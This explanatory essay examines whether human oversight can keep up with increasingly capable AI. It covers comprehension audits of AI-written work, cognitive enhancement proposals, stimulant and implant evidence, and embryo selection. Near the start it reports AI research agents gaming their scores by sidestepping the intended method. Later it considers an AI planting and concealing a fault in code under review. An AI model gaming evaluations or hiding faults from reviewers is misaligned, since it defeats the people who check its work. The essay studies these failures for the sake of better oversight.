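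The success didn't carry over to a large model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents developed them on.

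A deeper problem with that method is that it assumes the strong model is honest. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from whether the strong model agrees with it, and corrects the labels before training. The strong model's own answers therefore count for more where the teacher is unreliable. That makes sense if the model is honest and only needs to be shown the task, but not if the supervisor is trying to establish whether it is honest.

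The agents could also submit results as often as they liked and receive scores based on correct answers, an advantage that overseers of superhuman work won't have. One agent cheated on mathematics by ignoring the teacher and telling the strong model to pick the most common answer. Another cheated on code by running the programs to see which ones worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts, but only because they still understood what the agents had done.

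### Keeping output within human understanding

A company can also limit its work to what its staff understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a way to enforce such a limit at AI companies. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

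To see whether this has begun, they studied code changes at 224 organisations with public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers may therefore be writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has improved, so this is only indirect evidence of less careful review.

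A comprehension audit resembles an oral exam. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people spend up to about 90 minutes explaining how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one of them must show adequate understanding of each important aspect. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the industry knows.

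If the team fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its right to release anything and must withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues want no penalties for individuals, so that staff admit what they don't know. The audits mainly address attention and independence, because someone who expects to explain her work has a reason to understand it before approving it.

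Auditors need only a sample to discover that a problem is widespread. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work is failing, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% is failing, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits, so auditors would also need to target work that looks risky.

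Holding 17 meetings would take only about 26 hours plus preparation. Keeping up with the agents is the greater burden. Suppose agents finish ten substantial changes a week and a team has time to understand four. The team must then hold back the other six or hire more people, and making the agents faster doesn't help. A company that accepts this limit may fall behind one that doesn't. Bodkin and colleagues recognise the pressure to weaken the audits and think binding rules for all competing companies would be the strongest protection.

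No AI company has tried the scheme yet, and its authors call their grading standards immature. People who understand a system can also still miss its faults. The refund engineer might explain the code's design perfectly and still not know what happens when a customer presses the button twice, unless an auditor thought to ask.

If AI produced valuable work that no expert could understand, even with unlimited time, a company would have to either give up that work or exempt it from the audits. Supporters of cognitive enhancement hope to avoid this choice by raising the limit of what people can understand.

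## The argument for making overseers more intelligent

Advocates of cognitive enhancement have different roles in mind for enhanced people. Some hope that enhanced people could keep up with AI and continue to review its work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want enhanced researchers to work out how to build AI safely while everyone else stops building it. Elon Musk wants to join people to AI through brain implants. An objection to one of these plans may not apply to another.

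### Three plans and their premises

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to keep up with AI by using brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect neurons to a machine. FXStreet (2023) reports that he expects them to shorten each exchange between a person and an AI from seconds to milliseconds. People could then take part in every decision, keep "meaningful agency" over the world and have less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI.

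Yudkowsky and Soares favour human enhancement but call trying to keep up with AI this way "doomed" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They compare the effort to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with Ford's Model T. Engineers might one day build a horse as fast as a racing car, but they would have racing cars well before that.

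Yudkowsky and Soares expect less of enhancement in their own plan. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the same site, they suggest that people "one or two steps beyond the level of researchers like Einstein" might solve the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that reliably pursues what people want. These researchers would need years or decades, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect them to finish before AI companies build superintelligence, so they write that "the race toward superintelligence still needs to stop."

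Musk said in Dubai in February 2017 that a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) reports that the following year he described the ultimate goal of Neuralink, his implant company, as "a long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence". His reasoning is mostly about speed. According to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he said in September 2026 that human communication peaks at about 100 bits per second, compared with trillions for computers, and that any technology that raised the human rate would improve alignment between people and machines.

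All three plans rest on some version of the same argument:

1. People as they are can't judge or align AI that is far more capable than they are.
2. It is possible to raise human intelligence enough to change that.
3. The enhanced people would use their abilities well.
4. There is enough time.
5. Nothing cheaper would do.

Whether anyone can raise intelligence that far, and soon enough, depends on what drugs, devices and genetic methods can do. The other premises matter whichever method people use.

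### A moving target and a fixed one

This example, with invented numbers, shows why it matters what enhanced people are used for. Suppose skill at some kind of review is measured on the rating scale that Engels and colleagues used for their oversight games. Today's overseers and AI are both rated 1,000. AI gains 100 points a year, while enhancement gives the overseers a single, immediate gain of 200 points.

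| Years from now | AI's rating | Chance that unenhanced overseers (1,000) succeed | Chance that enhanced overseers (1,200) succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 76% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 24% | 50% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 5% | 15% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.3% | 1% |

If the AI keeps improving, enhanced overseers do exactly as well as unenhanced ones would have done two years earlier, and after a decade both groups nearly always fail. To keep pace, people would need another 200 points every two years for as long as AI improved at that rate.

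Now suppose that solving alignment takes a rating of 1,150, regardless of how capable AI is at the time. Unenhanced people never reach that threshold, but enhanced people exceed it by 50 points. The same 200-point gain would not be enough if the threshold were 1,250. Nobody knows where the real threshold lies, and "one or two steps" beyond Einstein isn't a measurement of it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work.

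Reaching the threshold also doesn't help if someone builds dangerous AI before the researchers finish. If AI became uncontrollable in ten years and the theory took twenty, the enhanced researchers would be too late no matter how capable they were. The halt is therefore part of the plan, and if a long halt is politically impossible, the plan is too.

### Which failures intelligence would cure

People can judge some kinds of work by superhuman AI. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no reader follows, and a customer can show the refund engineer records of two payments. The claim that people can't judge superhuman AI is most plausible for work that has no quick check, such as a plan for making a new kind of AI safe.

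In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's researchers would fail at such a plan because people can't tell a real solution to alignment from one that merely feels right. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider alignment unsolvable. They compare the problem to alchemy, whose practitioners were sure they were close to making gold, though their confidence was no evidence that they were. Such mistakes usually do little harm, because an experiment fails and somebody tries again. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious mistake with superhuman AI could kill everyone, so researchers would have to be right before they had the evidence. They cite Einstein as proof that people occasionally manage this, since he arrived at general relativity mostly by thought, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

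Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to amplify human intelligence, generalises the point in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He argues that doing great good usually takes more understanding than doing great harm, just as healing a patient with a knife takes more understanding than injuring one. If people have only one attempt, they also can't rely on trial and error in place of thinking. Extra intelligence should therefore help people trying to make AI safe more than people trying only to make it powerful.

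The argument depends largely on whether developers get only one attempt. If they can find and fix failures in weaker systems, and the lessons hold for stronger ones, ordinary researchers can learn by trial and error, as they do in other fields. The case for exceptional foresight is much stronger if those lessons stop holding when AI becomes able to escape correction.

Greater intelligence would prevent only some of the failures in everyday review. A more intelligent engineer reviewing refund code might foresee that pressing the button twice quickly would send two payments. But she would still have little reason to look closely when faults are rare, and the growing volume of AI-written code could soon exceed what she could review, even at a faster pace.

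The share of an AI system's faults that an overseer catches depends on her comprehension multiplied by her attention. Suppose she could find 10% of the faults if she examined all the output, but she accepts 60% of it unexamined. She then catches 4% of the faults. Enhancement that raised the 10% to 50% would let her catch 20%, while better working conditions that cut her unexamined approvals to 20% would let her catch 8%. With both changes, she would catch 40%. Enhancement helps more in this example because the capability gap is so wide, but a company that enhanced its reviewers and left them tired and hurried would catch only half the faults it could have caught with both changes.

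The volume and boredom of review matter less in Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, because its researchers would spend years working on a theory instead of approving changes all day. The plan needs people who understand more and are less prone to self-deception.

### Whether intelligence reduces bias

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would notice when they were rationalising, or looking only for evidence that suited them. The researchers would still make plenty of mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident. Psychologists have studied whether more intelligent people are better at seeing their own biases.

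In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several common biases to people, then asked how prone they were to each one and how prone the average person was. Most people rate themselves as less biased than others, a tendency that psychologists call the bias blind spot. People who scored higher on any of the study's four measures of cognitive sophistication, which included self-reported scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, had larger blind spots. Scores on these measures were generally unrelated to performance on tests of the biases themselves, so the higher scorers' extra confidence was generally unjustified. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reviews these results.

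Some readers, including a *New Yorker* writer, have taken this to mean that intelligent people are more biased. In *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objects that West and his co-authors concluded only that sophistication doesn't shrink the blind spot.

Even the link with intelligence is unreliable. In a 2015 study, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues found no relation between the bias blind spot and verbal SAT scores, and a slightly smaller blind spot among people with higher maths scores. The two studies tested different biases, and both relied on self-reported scores.

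The blind spot may also come partly from how researchers ask about it. In the first of two experiments by Mandel and colleagues, 653 people rated their own proneness to bias at 4.20 out of 7 on average, and the average respondent's at 4.73. They had just read in the questions that people in general show these biases, so they could agree that the average person does simply by accepting what the experimenter said, without implying anything about themselves. Consistent with this explanation, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, while their ratings of themselves split almost evenly around it. This explanation received the most support of the three that Mandel and colleagues tested.

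So the evidence doesn't show that intelligence makes self-deception worse, but it gives little reason to expect that intelligence prevents it. None of the participants was anywhere near a step beyond Einstein, as Yudkowsky and Soares could point out, and no experiment can show what such people would be like. But their plan then depends on a benefit that appears only above the range anyone has studied. Experience isn't intelligence, but the most experienced radiologists still followed many wrong suggestions, which is a further reason for doubt.

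A willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs may matter as much as ability. Psychologists call this habit actively open-minded thinking, and employers can already test for it. According to Mandel and colleagues, people who score higher on it are more accurate in a variety of judgement tasks and less prone to some biases, though in the 2012 study they too had larger blind spots.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can talk themselves into falsehoods, but he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. People dismiss an abstract danger that may be twenty years away much more easily than they convince themselves they can fly and step off a roof. Understanding can make an abstract danger concrete. Someone who knows how viruses spread recoils from a used needle even if it looks clean, and he expects more intelligent researchers to recoil from dangerous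 AI in the same way. This is a reasonable guess about people with no stake in the answer, but researchers whose careers depend on building AI have a motive to keep thinking of the danger as abstract.

### Who would oversee the enhanced?

If ordinary people can't judge a mind far more capable than their own, they should also be unable to judge a person with such a mind. A government that received a theory of safe AI from enhanced researchers might have no way to tell whether it was right, or whether the researchers had designed it to give themselves power. Its approval would be as nominal as the approval of an AI's plan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised both possibilities in *Superintelligence*. *TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, shows cognitive enhancement as both a way to prepare for superintelligence and a risky path towards it.

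Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the *If Anyone Builds It* site that people come "pre-aligned". An enhanced researcher would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI system trained to sound friendly may have nothing like them underneath. The researchers would also stop well short of superintelligence, so they wouldn't have to keep their values intact while their minds grew millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares see a weaker "human alignment problem", including a possible grab for power, but think it is manageable if the candidates are visibly altruistic from the start, the enhancement is slow, and the institution around them has good incentives. They add in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the site, that people have a chance of telling who is really kind and who is "somewhat sociopathic".

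The reply is most convincing for small enhancements, but the plan requires a large one. A researcher slightly brighter than Einstein would still seem familiar, and her colleagues could probably follow her reasoning if she explained it. Each further enhancement makes success more likely but weakens the case for assuming that she is still like other people. The plan requires a level of intelligence high enough to solve alignment but low enough to stay recognisably human, and such a level may not exist. People would also have to judge which candidates are kind, and anyone who wanted power would have a strong incentive to seem altruistic.

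Sharing human values is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. By Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, people with perfectly ordinary motives, many of them brilliant, are building the systems that could kill everyone. More intelligence might just produce more such people. Benson-Tilsen, who takes this objection seriously, has several answers:

- Leaders of AI companies don't want to die, and more intelligent ones would find it easier to see the danger.
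- If large numbers of obviously more capable people said that building such AI was lethal, it would be harder for AI researchers to tell themselves that their critics don't understand the technology.
- A world with millions of geniuses working on cancer and ageing would have less reason to gamble on AI for the same benefits.

The answers about leaders and critics assume that more intelligent people would come to share his view of AI. Anyone who thinks he overstates the danger has no reason to expect that they would.

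Benson-Tilsen also borrows a "reversal test" from Bostrom. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. He admits this isn't a proof. At most it supports raising intelligence across society, and he warns that if only a few people have access to a powerful technology, they may escape the control of the majority. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would begin with a small group of this kind.

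The clearest advantage of enhanced people over AI is that societies already have ways to restrain people. Unlike an AI, an enhanced researcher can't copy herself. She has a reputation to lose, courts can punish her, and other enhanced researchers can check her work and expose her. Patients trust surgeons whose technique they can't judge for much the same reasons. Whether it would be right to create a group of enhanced people is a separate moral and political question.

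### Whether something cheaper would do

When reviews fail because people are tired or rushed, or see the AI's answer too early, external aids are easier to provide than enhancement and address the causes more directly. The argument that easier remedies are not enough is stronger for work that nobody understands. AI critics and debates have so far given human judges modest and unreliable help with such work. A machine-checked proof needs a formal statement of what it must prove, and nobody has written one for "this AI system will act in people's interests".

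Yudkowsky and Soares object to the obvious shortcut of having AI solve alignment. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that people could not check whether its solution was safe. The capability gap is most harmful here. The objection is weaker for the parts of the problem that break down into results people can test or prove. Enhancement would be needed mainly for the rest, including judging whether the parts together solve the whole problem.

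A long halt would also give unenhanced people more time, which governments could use to recruit and train alignment researchers for many years. Nobody has yet done this on a large scale. If intelligence follows a bell curve even at the extremes, roughly 250,000 people alive today are four standard deviations above average (an IQ of 160), and very few of them can be working on AI safety. If some living people already meet the threshold, finding them would cost far less than creating new ones. But Yudkowsky and Soares believe the threshold lies beyond Einstein, in which case recruitment would never reach it, though better teamwork might.

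Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold the strict form of the premise either. They call enhancement one of many options to explore after a halt, and the one they currently find most promising, but they invite people who dislike it to support the halt anyway. On this view, enhancement is a bet worth funding alongside others, which is much easier to defend than the claim that nothing else could work.

### Whose judgement would an implant carry?

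The faster connection Musk emphasizes could help people more with telling an AI in detail what they want than with overseeing it. The refund engineer's verdict of "approve" or "reject" carries one bit of information, which she could deliver in a hundredth of a second at 100 bits per second. Her review takes ten minutes because she has to understand the code. She would still need most of that time if Buterin's interface shortened each exchange with the AI to milliseconds.

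Getting information into the brain isn't obviously the bottleneck either. Yudkowsky and Soares write on If Anyone Builds It that screens already do this fairly well, because the visual system is good at absorbing words. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and neuroscientists are far from knowing how the brain stores those.

A Neuralink demonstration in October 2026 shows how a user can gain speed while losing oversight. A man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running on Musk's Grok model carried it out on his computer. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) contrasts this with moving a cursor by thought, where one task can take a hundred small actions and the user has to watch throughout. With the agent, he supplies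 a single intention and the AI works out the steps, so he can do far more with each thought but no longer controls each step.

An implant that helped its user think would raise a harder problem. Vance's *The Merge* describes the first Neuralink implant, which only reads signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Suppose a later implant could also supply ideas, and the engineer's drew them from the AI that wrote the refund code. She reviews the change and judges it sound. Her approval is a real check only if she would have judged the change unsound if it paid customers twice. An AI that overlooked that fault while writing the code would quite likely overlook it again when helping her review it, and one that had planted the fault would have no reason to mention it.

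If the implant drew on a separate AI, the engineer would have a second opinion, but she could get the same opinion from a screen. She might also find the implant's opinion harder to doubt, because if it reached her as a thought, she might not know that it came from the AI. In Anthropic's trial, most analysts explained their choices with the agent's arguments and few mentioned the agent, even though they had read its words on a screen.

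Musk has not consistently promised that people would stay in charge. Business Insider quotes him as saying in 2019 that with a fast enough interface "we can actually go along for the ride", which does not imply that people would be in control. In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that human control isn't feasible once AI far surpasses people, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He expects such AI to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, and he proposes to keep it friendly by training it to seek the truth and be curious about the universe.

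## Drugs, brain stimulation and implants for adults

Enhancement can help the people who oversee AI today only if it works on adults. Stimulant drugs, electrical stimulation and memory training are already available, but the gains are mostly small and limited to particular tests. Implants let some paralysed people communicate again, but that is different from making a healthy person think better.

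### What an effect size means

Researchers who test an enhancement usually report a standardised mean difference, which allows them to compare results from different tests:

effect size = (average score with the drug − average score with placebo) / standard deviation of the scores.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. An effect of 0.2 would lift an average person to about the 58th percentile. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of 0.2 is as large as a gain of three IQ points.

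That conversion describes the size of a gain and doesn't mean that anyone's IQ has risen. General intelligence is whatever is common to performance on many different mental tests. Someone who practises memorising digits gets better at it, but may be no better at spotting a flaw in an argument. To show a gain in general intelligence, researchers would have to find improvement across a broad set of tests that the participants hadn't practised.

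We also can't simply add an effect size to a reviewer's d′. Both are measured in standard deviations, but d′ is based on how much one reviewer's impressions of the work vary, while an effect size is usually based on how much scores vary between people.

### Stimulants

Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy and methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared these drugs or d-amphetamine with placebo in healthy, rested adults.

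| Drug and ability | Effect size | Same size in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, all tests | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Modafinil, updating what one holds in memory | 0.28 | 4.2 |
| Methylphenidate, all tests | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 6.5 |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 6.3 |
| Methylphenidate, holding back a wrong response | 0.27 | 4.1 |
| d-Amphetamine, all tests | 0.21 (not significant) | 3.2 |

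The result for holding back responses stops being statistically significant if any one of four studies is left out. The confidence interval for d-amphetamine runs from −0.06 to 0.47, so the data are compatible with a moderate improvement as well as with none, although Roberts and colleagues conclude that the drug produces no improvement.

The true effects may be smaller than those in the table, because Roberts and colleagues couldn't obtain usable data from 22 published papers, many of which reported no effect. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, that found no effect on many measures of executive function, memory and creativity. The trial was large enough to detect medium effects but could have missed small ones.

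These studies also provide little evidence about long-term use. Roberts and colleagues analysed the effects of single doses, mostly in people in their twenties, whereas an overseer might want to take a drug every working day for years. Methylphenidate has a high potential for abuse, and an overdose can cause hallucinations, paranoia and seizures. Modafinil is less risky, though large overdoses can cause anxiety, insomnia and tremor.

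One likely reason for the small gains is that healthy people have little to correct. The drugs raise levels of dopamine and related brain chemicals, which Roberts and colleagues describe as consistently low in people with ADHD. According to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, too little dopamine can make it hard to focus, while too much can make people impulsive and impair their control over their thinking. A dose that helps a patient could therefore raise a healthy person's dopamine above the best level.

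Drugs can also correct some of the effects of tiredness. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which modafinil improved memory and executive function more in sleep-deprived people than in rested people. It might bring a reviewer on a night shift closer to her normal standard, although a night's sleep would too. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* finds a "stark discrepancy" between what people expect of such drugs and what they do. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil are no more effective than computer training, exercise or sleep.

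### More effort, less method

Most of these studies used short tests of a single ability. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested the same three drugs on the knapsack problem, which requires a plan. A person chooses among items with different weights and values to find the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. Picking the items with the most value per kilo often fails, because one heavy item can leave part of the limit unused when the remaining items are too heavy to add, so a good solver has to compare combinations methodically.

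Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions, at least a week apart. In each session they took a different drug or a placebo, without knowing which, and attempted eight problems twice.

The participants found the best solution about half the time. The drugs didn't significantly change that, but they slightly lowered the value of the sets people chose, even though methylphenidate and d-amphetamine made them work much harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. Each move gained them less value, and their first full knapsack had less in common with the best solution. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people more persistent and less systematic.

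People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, while weaker performers showed the opposite pattern. If this also holds for reviewing, it is a problem, because employers would presumably choose reviewers who are already methodical. However, each person made only a few attempts per session, which gives a noisy measure of skill, so the finding needs to be replicated.

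Careful review takes both persistence and method. If a stimulant got the refund engineer to examine 60% of the code instead of 40%, the share of faults she caught in that code could fall from 80% to about 53% before she found fewer faults overall. A drug might therefore help with long stretches of simple checking, where her attention would otherwise lapse. It looks less promising for finding the double refund, because she has to think of pressing the button twice. The 2010 review concluded that people on these drugs may overestimate their own performance, so she may also misjudge whether the drug is working.

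### Stimulation and memory training

Some devices stimulate the brain from outside the skull. The simplest ones send a current of one or two thousandths of an amp between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it may make them slightly more or less likely to fire. It commonly causes itching or tingling, and serious harm is rare.

In 2015, Jared Horvath, Jason Forte and Olivia Carter pooled experiments in which healthy adults had received one session of steady current. They ran 59 analyses of different mental abilities and found no significant effect in any. Critics objected that many of the analyses combined only a few small studies with different electrode positions and so could have missed real effects.

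Alternating current, which researchers can tune to the brain's own rhythms, has had better results. A 2023 meta-analysis of 102 studies by Shrey Grover and colleagues found small to moderate improvements in cognition. In an earlier experiment, they stimulated the brains of people aged 65 to 88 on four consecutive days, and the participants' memory for word lists was still better a month later. Those who started with the weakest cognition gained most, so the treatment may have restored lost memory more than it raised normal ability. No trial has shown that stimulation makes an expert better at reviewing complex work.

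In n-back, a popular memory-training exercise, a person watches a sequence of items and says whether each one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. People improve a great deal at n-back, but an overseer needs the improvement to transfer to other tasks.

In 2015, Jacky Au and colleagues estimated that n-back training raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, by 0.24 standard deviations, or about 3.6 IQ points. A larger 2016 review of 87 publications on working-memory training, by Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme, found no convincing gain in intelligence when the comparison group had also done some demanding activity. This comparison is fairer because people who have spent weeks on brain training may try harder on the final test than people who did nothing. Memory training probably mostly makes people better at tasks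 like the ones they practised.

### What implants can do now

Neuralink's implant has flexible threads that a robot inserts into the motor cortex. Electrodes on the threads record the brief voltage spikes of nearby neurons. While the user imagines moving a hand, software learns which patterns of spikes go with which direction, then uses those patterns to move a cursor. Speech implants work similarly, but they record from areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. Software estimates which sounds the user is trying to make, and a language model helps turn them into words.

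The US Food and Drug Administration has let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, the late stage at which a company collects the main evidence for approval. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, reported the decision on 26 November. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, quotes the company as saying it has worked with "30+ participants". The announcement didn't give the trial's size or length, and the implant remains experimental. Synchron, a rival that threads its electrodes into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, also started small, with six people in the US trial it reported on in 2024.

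Thirty people are enough to show that a device can work but too few to establish that it is safe. If a serious complication affected one patient in fifty, there would be a 55% chance of seeing none among 30 patients. A company may also stop supporting its device. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) describes people with retinal implants who still have the hardware in their eyes after the major manufacturers went out of business.

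A paralysed person may reasonably accept these risks to communicate again. A healthy reviewer has much less to gain, as a comparison based on figures from Zheng and Meister shows:

| Method | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant decoding imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 5 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
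| Comfortable spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

Implants have improved since then. *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (Moran, 2026) describes people using them at home to communicate at speeds approaching natural conversation. But an implant that matched the speed of conversation wouldn't help a healthy person, who can already talk that fast.

Devices that need no surgery are slower still. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, users pointing at targets with the Brainfingers headset achieved less than 0.5 bits per second, compared with about 5 or 6 for a mouse.

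A few experimental implants stimulate the brain as well as reading its signals. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that stimulating the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, improved memory by about a third in a small group of epilepsy patients. The stimulation used patterns of activity recorded when each patient had remembered something correctly. This is closer to cognitive enhancement than moving a cursor, but epilepsy often damages memory, and the patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

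### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

Zheng and Meister argue against the idea behind Musk's hope of merging people with AI, which is that people think much faster than they can speak or type. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

They measure this by counting only differences that matter to the task. How hard a typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. An advanced typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

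The limit doesn't seem to come from slow fingers. In blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, competitors memorise the cube before they start turning it. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, and since a cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible positions, he took in roughly 12 bits per second. The senses collect about a billion bits per second, but the brain filters out nearly all of them.

Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that people have a rich stream of thought and only need a faster way to output it. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate a telephone could handle.

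Ten bits per second is a rough figure. The paper's estimates run from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. The difference hardly matters for the refund engineer. If her 4,000 lines average 40 characters, and code carries about one bit per character, as English does, the change contains about 160,000 bits. Reading it all at 45 bits per second would take about an hour, so in a ten-minute review she can take in about a sixth of it, however fast an implant delivers the code.

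The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles far more information. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report this objection and accept the limit for language, reading and deliberate choice. Reviewing an AI system's work consists mostly of these, so the objection does little to support the case for faster overseers. It would matter more for someone steering a robot by thought.

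Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes high-bandwidth implants, gives another reply in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He argues that a device has to record a lot of data to extract a little meaning, as a camera needs many pixels to read a short number plate. He also thinks patients want the experience of seeing or moving, and a sense of control, which a few bits per second can't provide. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients. But in a code review only performance on the task counts, and Angle concedes that by that measure present implants already exchange data fast enough.

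Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves more room for improvement. The measurements can't rule out that the brain forms plans faster than they show, because they all come from people using their ordinary senses and bodies. More electrodes could also reduce errors and shorten the path from intention to action. But Jiang expects diminishing returns, because the user still has to form an intention and confirm it. The brain also prepares words and actions that it then cancels. If an implant sent the engineer's approval as soon as she began to form it, she might lose the chance to reconsider.

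Much larger gains would probably require people to follow many lines of thought at once, and nobody knows why they can't. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this limit.

People can reason better even if there is a limit to how fast they think. Einstein presumably thought at about the same rate as everyone else. An implant could in principle improve someone's reasoning without speeding it up, but neuroscientists don't know what signals it would have to send.

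Copying an expert's brain activity wouldn't be enough to transfer a physical skill. Jiang points out that a pianist's skill depends on her hands, hearing and long practice at correcting mistakes, so her brain activity wouldn't fit another person's body. Whether an implant could transfer purely abstract knowledge is an open question.

### Two speculative routes

Adult gene editing would change the DNA in a living person's neurons. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, and nearly all have tiny effects, so a large gain would require many edits. In 2023, two writers on the forum LessWrong argued that this might be possible. But no one has a safe way to deliver hundreds of precise edits to most of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Some variants may also act mainly while the brain is growing, in which case editing them in an adult would achieve little.

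Whole-brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it as software. Zheng and Meister calculate that about 50 terabytes would be enough to describe the strength of every connection in a human brain, so storage isn't the obvious obstacle. The missing step is to work out from a scan how each neuron and connection behaves. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Such a diagram shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how they respond or how experience changes them. A human brain also has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

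If emulation worked, a company could copy its best reviewer and run the copies faster than any living person can think. That would relieve the shortage of reviewers, but people would then have to oversee minds that, like AI systems, work too fast for them to follow.

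## Embryo selection and gene editing

No drug or device for adults comes near the gains that Yudkowsky and Soares's plan requires. Genetic methods might eventually produce them, because nobody has inherited all the genetic variants that favour intelligence. Parents can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted IQ, for an expected gain of a few points. Much larger gains would require methods that nobody has yet made work in people, and the children would have to grow up before they could oversee AI.

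### How a company ranks embryos

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, which are places where people's DNA differs, usually by a single letter. Researchers collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. For each variant, they estimate how much higher or lower people score on average for each copy they carry, and they shrink the estimates that could easily be flukes. A person's polygenic score is then

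b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

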